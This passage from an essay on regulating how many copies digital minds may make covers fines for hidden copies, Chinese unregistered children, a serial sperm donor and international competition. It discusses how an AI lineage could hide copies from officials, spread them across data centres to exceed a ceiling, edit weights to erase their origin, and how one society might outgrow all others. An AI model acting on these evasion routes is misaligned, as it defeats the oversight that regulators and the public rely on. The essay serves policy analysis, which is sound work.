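Suppose officials find A's 70 hidden copies. Deleting them, as officials might switch off an unlicensed machine, would kill 70 people for something their maker did. Pausing them until A had room under its ceiling would be little better, because if A lost one of its 50 legal members a year, the last of the 70 would wait 70 years.

Letting the copies live makes deterrence more expensive. At an interest rate of 10% and a 5% yearly chance of discovery, a single fine of F credits on a hidden copy has a present value of

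F × 0.05/(0.10 + 0.05) = F/3.

If the 51st copy keeps earning 69 credits a year for A after its discovery, it is worth 690 credits to A, so the fine has to be at least 2,070. If A loses the copy on discovery, the copy is worth only 460, and a fine of 1,380 is enough.

A court could get the lower figure without killing anyone by freeing the copy. The court would cancel the copy's debts to its maker and any promise to hand over wages, so A would lose the income while the copy kept its life and job. Lenders who finance hidden copies would lose their money too. Freeing the copy would not deter a lineage that counts its members' happiness as its own, because the freed copy would still be doing well.

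The prospect of being freed also gives hidden copies a reason to come forward. If each of the 70 independently had a 1% chance of reporting the site each year, the chance of at least one report in a year would be about one in two, twice what officials need to deter A. But copies of one mind might all decide the same way. A lineage that wanted more members for their own sake could also make hidden copies, then report them to get them legal status. Counting freed copies against A's future allowance would remove most of that advantage.

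Punishment may not deter some makers at all. Bostrom and Shulman imagine groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, and suggest aiming sanctions at that goal or at whoever created the group. Their proposal to limit the political power of copies from illegal mass replication targets the goal if it is to win elections, and reduces the damage if deterrence fails. But it wouldn't discourage someone who makes copies to work in a hidden office, and it leaves the copies with fewer rights even though they are innocent. Making the copies share their maker's existing vote would remove the same incentive and still give them some say.

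### China's unregistered children

China's birth quotas show what can happen to people whose births exceed a legal limit. A Chinese citizen needs a household registration, or hukou, to use public services. NDTV reports that the one-child policy barred extra children from registration unless their parents paid a large fine, which many could not afford. According to Xinhua's *China working to register 'black' citizens* (2016), the 2010 census found about 13 million people without registration. Some local officials had refused to register children born in breach of the rules, and some parents had kept quiet about them for fear of punishment.

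Caixin's *Going the Last Mile on Hukou Reform* (2016) puts the number of people without a hukou at roughly 1% of China's population, and cites a finding by the country's economic planning agency that 60% of them were born in breach of the one-child rule. That is nearly eight million people. The others included orphans and people without birth certificates. As Gan wrote in the South China Morning Post, people without a hukou could not get basic education or health care, marry or open a bank account.

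Much of the penalty fell on the children, although it was their parents who had broken the rule. *State Council urges registration of 'hukou-less' citizens* (2016), published on a government website, concedes that "certain policy barriers" had left these people's civil rights poorly protected. According to The Himalayan Times' *China to grant residence rights to 13 million unregistered citizens*, the new policy was to register everyone regardless of family planning rules. Local practice was slower to change. Caixin's *China Keeps Fines for One-Child Policy Even after Rule Change* (February 2016) describes a seven-year-old second child who had no hukou because families who had broken the old rules still had to pay before registering their children.

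If banks and public offices refuse to deal with unregistered digital minds, they could create the same kind of underclass. The lesson that carries over best is to register every mind that asks and fine its maker separately. The number of hidden children is a poor guide to the number of hidden copies. Chinese parents hid millions of births even though a hidden child could miss out on an education. A copy arrives already educated and never needs a doctor, so its maker would give up much less by hiding it.

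### The donor with 197 children

Limits on sperm donation are the closest human equivalent to a per-lineage ceiling, and they have failed in a way that software would make worse. Clinics used one Danish man's sperm to conceive at least 197 children, according to EBU's *Donor 7069* (2025), an investigation by European public broadcasters. The European Sperm Bank made his sperm available to 67 clinics in 14 countries between 2006 and 2023. Doctors later discovered that some of it carried a mutation that greatly raises the risk of cancer, and several of the children have fallen ill.

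| Country of treatment | National limit | Use of this donor |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 6 women | 38 women, 53 children |
| Spain | 6 children | 35 children |
| Denmark | 25 families (recommended, not binding) | 99 children, including 49 in at least 33 Danish families |

Belgian officials found only one clinic that had broken the limit of six women by itself, with nine, according to The Brussels Times' *Genetic issues and broken legal limits*. The other clinics each stayed within six, but nobody enforced the limit on the total across clinics. A Danish official told the broadcasters that compliance was "a trust-based system". The sperm bank blamed poor reporting by clinics, weak systems and patients who travel abroad for treatment.

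Belgium's regulator has identified 121 breaches of the six-women rule, 31 of them reported in 2026. It attributes the recent rise partly to more inspections and better reporting, so the figures don't show that breaches are becoming more common. It also says the figures are incomplete.

The Netherlands has since tried counting sperm donations centrally. *New rules in the Netherlands to limit number of children* (Kay) reports that officials could not enforce an earlier limit of 25 children without breaching donors' anonymity. A national register now gives each donor 12 codes, which work much like copying permits that nobody can sell. But men can still donate outside the clinics. *We have to stop this man* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a Dutch donor with at least 121 children who found most of the women online. Days later, *Donante de esperma asegura ser padre de 199 niños en cuatro países*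 (Tejedor, 2026) reported that the donor had admitted to fathering 199 children.

In July 2026 the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) called for an EU donor register and a limit of 50 families per donor, eventually falling to 15 or fewer. It expects tighter limits to make treatment slower and more expensive and so push some people towards private donors. Hanson similarly warns that limits on copying digital minds could lead to hidden copies.

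If each data centre checked only its own copies, a digital lineage could exceed its ceiling as this donor did, by spreading its members around. It could do so in minutes, whereas the donor's children were born over many years. Related copies would also be harder to trace. Donor-conceived people can find their half-siblings with a DNA test decades later, but a maker can edit a copy's weights or delete the records of where it came from.

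### Places that don't restrict copying

A country with a perfect register would still have to compete with countries that had none. Bostrom argues that this competition would defeat any local attempt to control evolution, including his own plan to tax some kinds of mind and subsidise others. A state can decide which minds flourish within its borders, but if its policy makes it less productive, rivals without such a policy will grow faster and eventually marginalise it. A state that foresees this may give up its policy long before any rival overtakes it. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, could maintain control, because it would have no rivals.

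Hanson makes a similar forecast but doesn't want a world government. He expects that a national ban on uploading would only delay it until another country allowed it. In the io9 interview, he predicts that if most places are cautious, the emulation economy will develop in the few that aren't, and those places will soon dominate the world.

Rapid copying makes the threat urgent. Suppose a permissive country starts with 1% of the world's digital minds and doubles its number every month, while the number elsewhere stays constant. After seven months, it would have more than all other countries combined.

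Bostrom makes an exception for policies that maximise a country's productivity, and this matters a great deal for limits on copying. If extra copies cause power cuts, a flat tax that prevents them leaves the three lineages' country 630 credits a year better off, so it should grow faster than a rival that lets the power fail. A ceiling of 50 that exists to protect elections is different. It gives up copies worth 2,460 credits a year, and a rival that doesn't care about elections will happily run them. Making copies share a vote protects elections too, and it costs no output at all. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest against limits on the number of productive copies, and weak against rules about votes and grants. (China limited births for over three decades and grew far more powerful in that time, but a country with fewer babies doesn't lose any workers for many years.)

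A treaty could protect the more costly limits. Bostrom accepts that a singleton might be a stable alliance of leading powers, or a widely shared moral code that enforces itself. A working treaty would therefore fit his theory, which doesn't require a world government, but the treaty would have to cover every country able to grow quickly. ESHRE thinks a worldwide treaty on sperm donors would take immense political effort and be hard to enforce. A treaty on copying digital minds could be harder still, because governments have more reason to fear a rival with more digital minds than one with more sperm donors.

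Each country would also suspect the others of copying in secret. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AIs that two rivals build together to enforce an agreement. An AI could also inspect a rival's data centres and forget any secrets it saw before returning home. Both ideas fail if one side can hide a flaw in the AI from the other. To guard against this, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, but this works only if the less skilled side can design a good enough bot.

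Border charges would need less agreement. A country with a copy tax of 20 credits could charge 20 credits on imported services for each year of untaxed copy labour used to produce them. Lineages would then gain nothing by moving abroad and selling back to their old customers. But customs officers would have to find out how many copies did the work, and a foreign seller could claim that ordinary software had done it. The charge also protects only the home market. It might slow copying elsewhere if the countries that impose it buy most of what digital minds produce, but it would have little effect on a permissive country that sold mainly to its own copies.

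Controlling hardware would reach further, since no copy can run without a processor. If a few countries made all the advanced chips, they could limit how fast anyone's population grew, even without a world government. AULA includes a version of this, in which some devices hold an agent's credentials and apply its rules in hardware. But a limit on the total would not stop one lineage from taking most of it. Better software would also weaken the limit. If the computation needed to run a mind halved every year, the same chips could run about a thousand times as many minds after ten years.

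Countries shut out of the market would also have a strong incentive to build their own factories. Bostrom and Shulman point out that most of the resources even in the solar system lie in space, where existing territorial arrangements offer no stable framework. They expect a society with access to those resources to outgrow other societies until they could no longer resist it. A group of countries that controlled every chip factory on Earth would therefore still need an agreement about who may build factories in space.
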